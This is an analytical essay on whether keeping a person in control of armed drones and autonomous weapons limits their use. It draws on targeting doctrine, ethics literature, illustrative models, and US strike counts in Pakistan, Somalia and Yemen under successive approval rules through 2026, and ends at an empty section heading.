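# Does human control over drones and autonomous weapons limit how they are used?

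## What human control of a weapon means and what it might restrain

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A pilot flies it and fires its weapons from a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres from the target. The United States has carried out most of its drone strikes since 2001 with two models, the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and several other countries. A person fired the weapon in every one of those strikes. According to *Losing Humanity* (2012), an article on the robotics news site Robohub, a human operator authorized every military strike by a robot at that time. Governments now developing weapons that can choose their own targets often promise to keep a person in control, on the assumption that a person restrains the use of force. The drone campaigns offer a way to check that assumption by examining what the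 person's presence prevented.

### Remotely piloted and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted weapon is an armed aircraft, boat or vehicle that a person steers and fires from a distance. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Neither needs a crew on board, so an observer can't tell from the lack of a crew whether a person or the weapon itself selects the targets.

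Writers usually sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. The common definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, as with the Reaper, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can work this way, and Heller (2023) cites it as an autonomous weapon with a long history of defensive use. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises. The nearest long-established example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. It can circle for up to two and a half hours after launch, according to WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021). That law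 journal article places the Harpy between the upper levels of autonomy because its users commonly program specific objectives before launch.

These labels describe how a weapon is operated more than the weapon itself. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing systems fit several of the official US definitions depending on their mode, and gives the example of C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Heller has the same difficulty with two attack drones from the war in Ukraine, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher. A person normally supervises their missions. Heller could not establish whether either side had ever flown them without supervision, and a drone's wreckage would not show whether it had been supervised.

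Official terms add some confusion. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts weapons whose operator can override them as "autonomous weapon systems". Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted that the directive's first version did the same, whereas the campaigners' own term, "fully autonomous", covers a supervised weapon only when the supervision is very weak. The directive calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, even if software finds, tracks and ranks the targets and times the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. In July 2026, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described a field with no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

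### The steps of an attack

Other people make most of the decisions before a drone pilot pulls the trigger. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, traced the sequence of these decisions in NATO operations by attending targeting courses and exercises and talking with more than fifty practitioners. Military doctrines divide the process into different numbers of phases, but the steps are essentially the same.

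An attack begins with a political decision to use force. In NATO, the member states' representatives in the North Atlantic Council must issue a directive before formal planning starts. They set the campaign's aims and limits and approve broad sets of permissible targets. In a national campaign, a president or cabinet fills this role. These political leaders can prevent the whole campaign by refusing to authorize it, and nobody below them has comparable power.

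A commander then turns the political guidance into objectives, tasks and rules, including limits on harm to civilians. Commanders can partly refuse by ruling out certain attacks that the politicians would have allowed. How well they do so depends on their guidance, which Ekelhof describes as often very broad and vague. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff who lose sight of the objectives may slide into "blind target servicing".

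The next step is choosing targets. Analysts study possible targets, check the intelligence on them, confirm that they are lawful and useful to the campaign, and rank them in a list. An analyst who thinks the evidence is weak can keep a person or building off that list. According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so if people refuse attacks in significant numbers, many of the refusals probably happen at this stage, far from the weapon.

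Planners then match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian harm. They can propose a smaller bomb, a different time or no attack. The laws of war forbid an attack if its expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) stresses that no formula converts one into the other, so a person has to judge whether the harm is excessive. A military lawyer may advise that the attack would be unlawful, but that stops it only if the commander accepts the advice.

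The officer who orders the strike and the crew who carry it out come last. The laws of war require them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate. Boulanin and colleagues list this duty among those that bind everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack. A drone crew can therefore refuse to strike, and sometimes must. But the crew see the target through a camera and rely on what others have told them about why it was chosen.

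An autonomous weapon changes the end of this sequence. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers any person or object in its area that matches its target profile. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. If nobody supervises the weapon, activation is a person's last certain chance to refuse. The user can still exercise control by restricting the type of target, the area and the duration, or by choosing a place with no civilians.

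The main dispute is whether such earlier decisions can replace a person at the end. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that armed forces may lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, if they follow steps like NATO's and if people decide when and how to deploy the weapon. But facts can change after the decision. Enemy soldiers may leave a house, which then ceases to be a military target, or a family may walk into the street beside it. This matters more the longer the time between activation and impact. The scene has little time to change when a ship's gun engages a missile seconds after detecting it, at least if the crew switched the gun on for that threat. It has much more time to change while a drone circles for two and a half hours.

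### How often, at whom, and with how many mistakes

Human control over weapons could limit how often a government uses force, whom it targets, or how many errors get through. Public discussion tends to treat these as the same thing, but a measure that limits one may not affect the others.

The clearest evidence concerns errors. CNA (2018), a US research organization that analyses military operations, found that misidentification lay behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch, believing him to be a combatant. People made all of these decisions and could have held their fire. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had planners consider the risks to civilians before an operation, for instance by first watching an area long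 enough to learn what normal civilian activity looked like there. According to CNA, this helped reduce civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to the missions.

That is good evidence that rules and planning can reduce errors, but much weaker evidence about how often forces attack. "No apparent cost" means that the force still achieved its aims, which it could have done with fewer attacks, the same number or more. The Department of Defense openly aims to limit errors rather than the number of attacks. In its directive, it asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

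Better control can lower the error rate of strikes without reducing the number of mistaken strikes. Suppose a government carries out 100 strikes a year and 10 of them hit the wrong people. Better procedures then cut the error rate from 10 percent to 5 percent, but the government doubles its strikes to 200. It still hits the wrong people 10 times a year, although officials could truthfully report that control had halved the error rate. Conversely, a president who halves the number of strikes and leaves the procedures alone will halve the mistakes without making any single strike more careful.

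Choosing whom to target is a separate matter. If leaders decide to treat drivers who bring food to an armed group as fighters, and drone crews identify every driver correctly, the crews make no mistakes by their own government's standard. But they kill people whom another government would have spared. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target, along with unacceptable levels of collateral damage. This definition judges the outcome largely by the commander's intention, so it does not identify cases where that intention was itself wrong.

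The person at the trigger can therefore do little to limit some of this. A pilot can decline a particular shot, but politicians and commanders mostly determine how many strikes take place in a year and which categories of people may be killed. A promise to keep an operator in the loop does not bind them.

### Nominal and effective control

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, observes that "human in the loop" appeals because it describes a complicated relationship simply, and that people find it reassuring to have a place in or on the loop. The phrase describes where the person is but not what the person can do there. Control is nominal when a person has the formal power to approve or stop an attack, whether or not they can use it well. It is effective when the person also has the information, time, authority and willingness needed to refuse.

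People on opposite sides of the debate accept some version of this distinction. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, treats a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to count. Its report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, as saying that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

Information means knowledge of the target and its surroundings as well as of the machine. The Department of Defense requires displays that show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions they are responsible for and how to switch functions off. These requirements are sensible, but they mostly concern the machine, and an operator who understands the display perfectly may still mistake a sickle for a rifle.

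Operators have the least time to intervene in air defence, where a missile may be seconds away. Under the directive's definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which allows some damage before they do.

Authority means that others cannot override an operator's refusal. If a superior can hand the strike to another crew a minute later, the pilot who declined has not prevented it. Willingness is the hardest of the four to design for. An operator may fear blame for letting an enemy escape, share the commander's view of the target, or accept the software's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. For this reason, Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, starts from the psychology of human decisions and proposes classifying weapons by level of human supervisory control instead of the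 usual division into autonomous and semi-autonomous.

If any one of the four is missing, control is only nominal, whether the person is in the loop or on it. An operator who must approve each target within a few seconds, based on a software recommendation, is in the loop but has very little control. A supervisor who is only on the loop may have a lot of control when watching a slow unmanned boat on an empty sea, with a reliable radio link and clear orders to stop it when in doubt. Effective control does not guarantee restraint, because a person who is fully able to refuse a strike may look at the evidence and agree to it.

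### Why the effect is hard to measure

Strikes that somebody called off are hard to count because they leave no crater, witnesses or press report, and armed forces do not routinely publish how many attacks their analysts, lawyers or crews have stopped. CNA's Afghan cases have the same limit, since they show errors that people missed but cannot show how many errors people caught.

Even a full record of refusals would be hard to interpret. A commander who rejected one proposed target in a hundred might be approving targets with little scrutiny, or the staff might have learned not to propose targets the commander would reject. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases, even though control would be working very well in the second.

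Data on strikes are poor. Governments keep much of the detail secret, and outside groups that count the dead from local and press reports often reach different totals from the official ones, partly because the two sides disagree about who was a civilian. The decisions made before a strike are even harder to observe. Ekelhof had unusual access, and she notes how difficult it can be for a civilian to obtain targeting material. Her evidence shows how the process works but not how often someone in it said no to a strike.

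The most serious obstacle is the lack of a comparison group. Measuring what operators prevented would require a fleet of similar drones flying similar missions without operators, and the United States never flew one. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake, which would help if states kept and released the records. Comparing a Reaper with a fighter jet may reveal something about distance or the pilot's own safety, but it can't isolate the effect of human control because a person decides to fire in both cases. The remaining comparisons keep the person and vary something else, such as the rules before and after a policy change or the advice a machine gives. Wars change in many ways at once, so casualties may fall after a new rule as much because fighting has eased as because of the rule.

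## Theoretical arguments for and against restraint

Much of the debate rests on reasoning about incentives, because nobody can test the question by flying a fleet of drones without operators. Some writers expect operators to restrain force because a person at the controls has feelings and fears and can refuse to strike. Others expect little restraint because leaders risk less by sending a drone than by sending a crew. The two views are compatible, since careful operators may work for a leader who orders strikes too readily.

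### Blame, reluctance and refusal

A court can't imprison software for an unlawful killing. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) argues that it may also be unfair to blame a commander who had no effective control over an autonomous weapon, or designers whose system adapted to its surroundings after they had finished with it. Wrongful killings could then recur with nobody to answer for them. He cites the ethicist Alex Leveringhaus, who warns that soldiers would gain a new version of the "only following orders" defence by blaming the drone. An operator in the loop would be accountable, at least on paper, and an operator who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check the target again.

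Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. They ask instead whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they think some autonomous weapons would. Blame is also a limited restraint in practice, because it deters an operator only if somebody investigates, and it deters people from breaking rules but not from following bad ones.

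Operators may be reluctant to kill even when no court would punish them. In his book *On Killing*, Dave Grossman argued that killing gets easier with distance, and that bomber crews in the Second World War could kill civilians partly because they never saw them. Enemark replies that a drone's camera undoes this effect, because the crew can watch one person for weeks from thousands of miles away. American operators have described seeing future targets drink tea, buy cigarettes and go to evening prayers, and one Air Force officer said that such familiarity "makes it a little difficult to pull the trigger". An operator who kills anyway may suffer moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame at having violated their own sense of right and wrong. Enemark wants states to reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because the people under the drone benefit when its operator feels that risk.

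The argument that operators' reluctance to kill restrains drone use is plausible, but moral injury is weak evidence for it. A former operator's distress shows that reluctance was present but did not prevent the strike. Enemark concedes that the few who speak publicly may not be typical. Crews can also dull their reluctance through the language they use. US targeting staff have used "MAM" for a military-age male and "bugsplat" for a strike's destructive effect, and a former airman recalled crews calling children on the screen terrorists in training. When a drone supports troops under fire, the crew may see the target only briefly and may feel that they are saving lives. Reluctance should therefore be greatest in the long-planned killing of one person far from any battle. But senior commanders are likely to take the closest interest in such strikes, so the pressure to go ahead may also be greatest.

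Some operators have reportedly gone further and refused. Enemark retells a story from Wayne Phelps's book *On Killing Remotely* about Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and terrorism suspect in Yemen. Members of a US military drone unit refused to kill him because they thought it illegal to kill an American without trial. Their commander lost the post, the CIA took over the mission, and a drone killed al-Awlaki on 30 September 2011. The account comes from a single anonymous interview. If it is accurate, it supports both sides of the debate, because the operators refused on principle but their refusal did not prevent the killing.

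Refusals may have more effect in strikes that matter less to a government. British Reaper crews could reportedly decline to fire when civilians might die, and sometimes did. An American Reaper pilot supporting ground troops must consent to the weapon's release even after the ground commander has cleared the strike. Janina Dill's proposal, which Enemark discusses, would give crews a formal right of conscientious objection to individual strikes. It would protect the objector's career and conscience, but it would not by itself stop commanders from giving the strike to another crew.

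Advocates of autonomous weapons reply that human feelings cause many of the worst acts in war. The roboticist Ron Arkin argues that machines, which feel neither fear nor anger, could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, but they can also shoot when ordered not to. Enemark objects that comparing machines with soldiers' past record leaves out how much soldiers might improve. He adds that autonomous weapons could make individual attacks more lawful and still do more harm in total if their speed made conflicts escalate.

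### Time to look

Enemark uses a British drone crew member's account to show what an operator can do with time and a good camera. Before sunrise, the crew watched a man leave a compound and start digging behind a building. A soldier on the ground thought he was planting a bomb and began seeking permission for a strike. The crew disagreed and kept watching, and after an hour they could see that he was sowing a small patch of ground.

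Drone crews have more time to decide whether to strike, partly because they are not in danger themselves. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe how crews of earlier aircraft had to choose between flying low to aim better and staying high to avoid enemy fire. A drone's pilot is safe at any height, and the aircraft can stay overhead for much longer than a fighter jet. The pilot can therefore wait for better evidence, or for bystanders to leave.

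This advantage shrinks when friendly troops need help at once. The satellite link also delays pictures and commands by up to several seconds, and Enemark suspects that this delay is why a British strike in 2018 killed a civilian who rode his motorbike across the target area. Watching for longer also doesn't help if the attacker defines the enemy badly. In a "signature strike", the attacker doesn't know who the target is but has observed behaviour that matches a pattern. If that pattern amounts to little more than being a man of fighting age in a certain district, another hour of watching will only confirm that the target fits the pattern.

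The philosopher Bradley Strawser goes further and argues that states have a duty to use drones. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, a state that can carry out a mission as well and as justly with a drone must not endanger a pilot. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes him describing the drone as one more step in a long history of moving warriors away from their enemies. The principle is hard to fault if the state would fly the mission anyway. But as Enemark points out, a state can also spare its pilots by not attacking. Strawser compares two ways of flying the same mission, so his principle doesn't settle whether the pilot's safety leads governments to choose more missions.

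### Leaders who risk no crew

Critics who think drones weaken restraint on the use of force usually appeal to moral hazard. Insurers coined the term for customers who take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. Kaag and Kreps, whose argument Walsh and Schulzke examine, apply the idea to governments. Drones remove the danger to the attacker's own forces but not to people near the target, so leaders may accept strikes that are harder to justify or less likely to work.

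Walsh and Schulzke raise a similar concern using the theory of bargaining between states. In this theory, a government compares what it could gain by force with what it would lose by fighting. War harms both sides, so there is usually a range of settlements that both would prefer. Nuclear weapons widen that range by making war ruinous. Drones have the opposite effect because their owner loses no pilots, kills fewer bystanders per attack if the weapons are as selective as promised, and needs fewer large bases and allies abroad. Even a real gain in precision can therefore make a government more willing to strike.

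Lower risk to a country's own forces may also weaken political checks, according to Corn (2017) in *Drone warfare and the erosion of traditional limits on war powers*. Enemark gives the example of Libya in 2011, where President Obama decided he could use armed drones without Congress's approval. The reasoning was that, with no American personnel deployed, the operation was unlikely to escalate far enough to harm US interests. In the preface to *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (Acheson, Bolton and colleagues, 2017), Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, sees little difference in principle between one missile from a jet and the same missile from a drone. He worries more that people who can safely kill a perceived threat halfway round the world will have less reason to look for other solutions.

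One reply is that force can also be too hard to use. Enemark notes that drones might let a government protect civilians from a massacre when it would not risk its own troops. Moral hazard also matters less in some wars. A country under invasion will fight with whatever it has, so Walsh and Schulzke expect any effect mainly in "wars of choice", where a government has workable alternatives. They found no such effect in their survey of Americans, although a public survey cannot show how a president would act.

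In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which Schleusener discusses in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Erik Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make force easier to use but argues that they also make some crises less dangerous. He predicts "more but milder conflicts" because leaders send drones where they would not send crews, but have less reason to retaliate when an enemy shoots one down. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed an estimated 150 people. He said that a crew on board would have made a big difference. A count of strikes would miss this benefit because it leaves out the attacks that leaders decide not to make.

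### The threshold model

Moral hazard could raise the number of strikes even when a person approves each one. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a leader has 100 opportunities to strike in a year. The leader rates their benefits evenly from 1 to 100 and strikes whenever the benefit exceeds the drawbacks. If the drawbacks of a strike are rated at 60, partly because the crew might die, the leader takes the 40 opportunities rated 61 or higher. If removing the risk to the crew lowers the drawbacks to 30, the leader takes 70.

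A person approves all 70 strikes. The total would return to 40 only if operators refused 30 of them, or 43 percent, and nobody else could carry those out. The additional 30 strikes are worth less, between 31 and 60 each, so the average benefit of a strike falls from 80.5 to 65.5. In a real campaign, this might mean striking an armed group's drivers and guards as well as its commanders.

More strikes do not prove worse judgment, because removing the risk to pilots can justify additional strikes. Suppose that every strike also does local people 20 units of harm, which the leader ignores. Counting that harm would reduce the number of strikes from 40 to 20 with a crew at risk, and from 70 to 50 without one. The leader therefore makes 20 unjustified strikes in either case, although total harm to local people rises from 800 units to 1,400 when no crew is at risk. The number of unjustified strikes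 stays the same because the model assumes that benefits are evenly spread. If minor targets outnumber major ones, as they probably do in most armed groups, removing the risk to crews increases the number of unjustified strikes as well. The model therefore supports Enemark's framing of the question as whether drones make force excessively easy rather than merely easier.

In the model, the government is one person who knows what each strike is worth, and the number of opportunities stays at 100. But a drone that watches an area for weeks may find new targets, which would raise the number of strikes further.

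### Shared responsibility

Operators carry out a policy that others chose, and this may change how they see their own part in it. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whose work Enemark uses, studied how people live with doing harm. Some hold a higher authority responsible, while others take comfort in how many people were involved. Some prison authorities have deliberately provided the second kind of comfort by loading one rifle in a firing squad with a dummy round, so that no marksman knows who fired a fatal shot. A drone strike already spreads responsibility among analysts, lawyers, commanders and crew.

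Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer, answers that an analyst does not share the pilot's experience of pulling the trigger. Some of the responsibility therefore stays with the crew, however many people took part. A larger group also gives more people the chance to notice a mistake, but this may not help if each of them assumes that someone else has examined the evidence.

### The filter model

A second model describes the person who reviews proposed targets. It too is illustrative:

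wrong approvals = N × f × (1 − c)

The number of wrong targets a reviewer approves depends on how many targets are proposed, what share of them are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones the reviewer catches. If 100 targets are proposed and 10 percent are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors approves 5 wrong targets. If software proposes 1,000 targets with the same share of errors, and the reviewer, under more pressure, catches only 20 percent of the errors, the reviewer approves 80 wrong targets.

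Most of that sixteenfold increase comes from volume. If the reviewer had still caught half of the errors, they would have approved 50 wrong targets. To keep the number at 5, the reviewer would have to catch 95 percent of the errors while handling ten times as many proposals. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises much less, from about 5 percent to about 8 percent if the reviewer approves every correct target.

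Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of mistakes as the number of targets rises, because they have less time for each one. A ten-hour day allows six minutes for each of 100 targets but only 36 seconds for each of 1,000. This problem bears on two of Enemark's six signs of meaningful human control, which are that people can exercise control in time and that they do not trust the software too much. Only evidence from actual wars can show how much time reviewers get in practice.

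Supporters of such software expect it to make fewer mistakes than human analysts, which in the model means a lower f. If only 2 percent of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, 16 wrong proposals are approved. The number of wrong approvals has still more than tripled, even though the software's error rate is one-fifth that of the original source of targets.

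Adding reviewers could help more. If they judge independently, five people who each catch 20 percent of the errors would together catch about 67 percent, reducing the wrong approvals from 80 to about 33. But shared responsibility can lead reviewers to rely on each other, and if the last four simply trust the first, the number stays at 80.

The model counts errors by the government's own standard, so it leaves out people whom policy wrongly defines as targets.

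### What the models predict

The two models describe different decisions and can both be true. Suppose the leader chooses 40 strikes when the crew is in danger and 70 when it is safe, 10 percent of those choices are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors. Wrong approvals then rise from 2 to 3.5 when the crew is safe. But a safe crew can also look longer. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 50 to about 71 percent, wrong approvals would stay at 2 even though the leader struck far more often.

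If the threshold model is right, governments that can choose whether to fight will strike more often, and at less important people, when their crews face no danger. The number of strikes will also rise and fall with political risk and presidential rules, even when the operator's job stays the same. It would count against the model if leaders were no more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, or if operators refused a large share of strikes and nobody else carried them out.

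The filter model predicts that wrong strikes will increase with the number of proposals, and faster if each proposal gets less attention. They should fall when planners propose fewer targets or check them better, and when reviewers have enough time and independent information. If reviewers kept catching the same share of errors at much higher volumes, that would be evidence against the fear that speed makes approval worthless, though more errors would still get through.

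If operators themselves are an important restraint, the record should contain cases in which an operator refused to fire and no other crew carried out the strike. Crews who had time to watch should also have killed fewer people by mistake than crews who had to fire quickly.

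## Strike counts under changing rules

The United States has had four sets of rules for strikes outside declared war zones since 2013, and a person fired the weapon under all of them. Comparing strike counts under each set is therefore a rough test of the threshold model, in which the number of strikes depends on leaders. If crews were the main restraint, that number should depend much less on who signs the orders. The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because each administration changed the rules for its own reasons and the wars were changing too.

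### Who had to approve a strike

Drone strikes already required many approvals before 2013. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked classified study of how the U.S. government authorized drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision-makers had to approve each strike, including the president, the task force that built the case, the regional commander, the CIA's chief of mission and the host government. A single objection stopped the strike. Two independent kinds of intelligence also had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organization, with no other intelligence contradicting them.

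In May 2013, President Obama adopted a formal procedure for approving strikes, set out in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). An agency that wanted to carry out strikes first proposed an operational plan. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed the plan, and the president decided on it. The agency then needed approval for each named person it wanted to kill. Its head could give that approval if the heads of the other departments all agreed and the president knew of the decision beforehand. If they did not all agree, or if the target was an American, the president decided.

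The same document required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatant. A named target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Capture had to be infeasible, and the local government had to be unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The president could approve exceptions to these conditions. The term "non-combatant" excluded anyone whom the government could lawfully target as part of an enemy force, so the protection depended on how officials classified people. The procedure did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", the official term for places that the government treated as war zones.

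The Trump administration replaced these rules in 2017. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), an agency proposed "operating principles" for a single operation or "a persistent campaign of direct action". The proposal stated the lowest level of official who could approve strikes and how often the agency expected to strike. The president had to approve action against a new group, but the deputies of the department heads could decide some later proposals without him. An agency no longer had to show that a particular man threatened Americans, as long as his group did and killing him served the wider campaign. In principle, this allowed strikes on minor members of a group.

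Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that the 2017 changes also lowered the required certainty about civilian casualties. The released text is less clear-cut, since it kept near certainty as the general rule but let agencies propose exceptions in their plans. It also gave agencies 14 days from the end of an operation or a whole campaign to report results to the White House, whereas Obama's rules required a report within 48 hours of a strike.

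President Biden's 2022 rules, set out in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, went further than Obama's. The president now approved every country plan and every name on the target list. A strike on anyone else needed an exception from him, either for that case or in advance as part of the country plan. But like the 2017 rules, the memorandum did not cover strikes to defend American forces or partners under attack. This gap was potentially large in Somalia, where American forces support the national army against al-Shabaab, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. CBS reports that the regional command typically authorizes such strikes without asking the White House.

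Most of what the public knows about the 2025 rules comes from unnamed officials. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive at a meeting in Germany with the leaders of US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia. When CBS reported this, he shared the story online with the word "Correct". Commanders no longer needed White House permission for each strike, and they could target a wider range of people than the senior leaders the Biden administration had focused on. An official told Air Force Times (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*) that a target must already have an official terrorist designation. CBS could not establish whether the older safeguards, such as the two kinds of intelligence, were still in force.

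The power to approve strikes moved down from the president to commanders, back up, and down again. The released parts of the three published texts give the crew no role in approving a strike.

### The counts

The longest-running totals used here come from New America, a think tank in Washington. Its totals for Pakistan appear in *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), and those for Somalia up to 2024 in *So This Is What ‘America First’ Looks Like*. The later Somalia figures come from AFRICOM. *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (Sampson, 2026) gives 124 strikes for 2025, and *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the count for 2026 up to 1 December. DeCamp adds that, by New America's figures, the 2025 total was higher than those of Bush, Obama and Biden combined, which leaves fewer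 than 25 strikes for Bush. For Yemen, Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* describes how the campaign developed but gives no yearly totals.

| President | Approval outside war zones | Pakistan | Somalia | Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2001–2009 | Before the published rules | 48 | Fewer than 25 | First strike in 2002 |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | From 2013, president approves plans and disputed names | 353 | 48 | Campaign against al-Qaeda grows from December 2009 |
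| Trump, 2017–2021 | From 2017, approval can pass to lower levels | 13 | 219 | Campaign against al-Qaeda peaks |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | From 2022, president approves plans and all names | None documented | 51 | Two strikes reported in 2023, neither confirmed |
| Trump, from 2025 | Commanders approve strikes | None documented by June 2025 | 124 in 2025; at least 104 by 1 December 2026 | More than 1,100 strikes on the Houthis in 2025; a few reported on al-Qaeda |

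US strikes in Somalia averaged 6 a year under Obama, about 55 in Trump's first term and 13 under Biden. The annual total then jumped from 10 in 2024 to 124 in 2025. The pace has since levelled off. AFRICOM carried out its 100th strike of 2025 on 22 November, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), and reached about the same number by about the same date in 2026. In April 2026, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) mentioned projections of more than 300 strikes for the year, which turned out to be far too high.

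The official figure may still be too low. In November 2026 Somali media reported a series of American strikes in Puntland, in the north-east, which AFRICOM denied carrying out. DeCamp cites a *Guardian* investigation into undeclared drone strikes there by the United Arab Emirates, which flies from a base it shares with American intelligence staff. Some strikes that local people attribute to the United States may therefore be Emirati.

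The campaign in Pakistan grew and shrank much earlier. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that kept its own count, recorded 5 strikes in 2007, 128 in 2010, 25 in 2014 and 13 in 2015 (*Monthly Updates on the Covert War*). New America counted 122 in 2010, the peak year. Nobody has documented an American strike there since mid-2018.

The number of strikes can change quickly when leaders want a different kind of war, as it did in Yemen. Between March 2025 and a ceasefire on 6 May, American forces carried out more than 1,100 strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. That is more than the table's totals for Pakistan and Somalia combined. The older campaign against al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch has become harder to follow. The US government has not confirmed a strike on the group since 2020, but New America tracked reports of one on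 23 May 2025 and of at least four more by the end of January 2026.

### How far the rules explain the numbers

Strike counts in Somalia seem to depend on who approves strikes, with few when the White House does and many when commanders do, but Pakistan doesn't fit this pattern. Strikes there had fallen from 128 in 2010 to 27 in 2013, the year Obama adopted his rules, and then barely changed in 2014. Ross and Serle (2014), in *The Year in Drone Strikes*, connect the decline with growing opposition from Pakistan's political and military leaders. In late 2011, after NATO forces killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border, Pakistan made the Americans leave an airbase that the CIA had used for drones, and strikes stopped for about two months.

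The looser rules of 2017 are even stronger evidence because they applied to both Pakistan and Somalia, yet strikes surged in Somalia and hardly changed in Pakistan. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) counted 13 strikes in Pakistan in 2015 and 2016 together, and 12 from the start of 2017 to mid-2018. New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) reported 47 U.S. strikes in Somalia in 2018, then a record. The United States carried out 63 there in 2019, although officials had said early that year that strikes would decrease.

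Biden's rules also came too late to explain the drop in strikes. Marine Corps Times, using a count by the *Long War Journal*, reports only 11 strikes in Somalia in 2021, the year before the memorandum. The decline came with the new president, whether through interim instructions to commanders or through different priorities. The numbers stayed low after the memorandum, at 18 in 2023 and 10 in 2024.

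The evidence that the rules affected strike counts is strongest for 2025, because the change came fast. AFRICOM told New America that it had declared ten strikes by 5 March, as many as in all of 2024 (*How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?*, 2025). Its commander, General Michael Langley, told the Senate in April that his new powers gave him "the capability to hit them harder", and a spokeswoman confirmed that the directive corresponded with the increase. IBTimes UK's article reports both statements and also quotes David Sterman, an analyst at New America, who saw "a demand signal from the White House for escalation". If Sterman is right, the president's wish for more strikes produced both the directive and the strikes, and the text of the directive may have mattered less than that wish.

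A changing threat explains some of the increase. Modern Diplomacy's *51 Precision Strikes in Somalia* found that 32 of the 51 strikes between January and mid-July 2025 hit the Somali branch of Islamic State and 19 hit al-Shabaab. Al-Shabaab was also growing stronger, and Oladipo notes that it had retaken important areas the Somali army captured in 2022 and 2023. But neither group became twelve times as dangerous between December 2024 and the following year. There were 16 strikes in 2022 and 18 in 2023, during the army's offensive, when air support would have been most useful.

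Strike counts also depend on how many drones and crews are available. The CIA reportedly doubled its drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan after Obama took office, as the war in Iraq wound down, which must have made it easier to reach the 2010 peak in strikes. Drones need trained crews, so a shortage of crews can limit strikes even when the rules would allow more.

The most plausible reading is that loose rules increase strikes where leaders or commanders already want more of them and the host government will cooperate, as in Somalia, but do little where those conditions are missing, as in Pakistan after 2016. Strict rules can hold back commanders who would otherwise strike more often, but only while the president wants to keep those rules. Biden's memorandum did not bind his successor, who returned strike decisions to commanders within weeks of taking office.

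### What the crews could have changed

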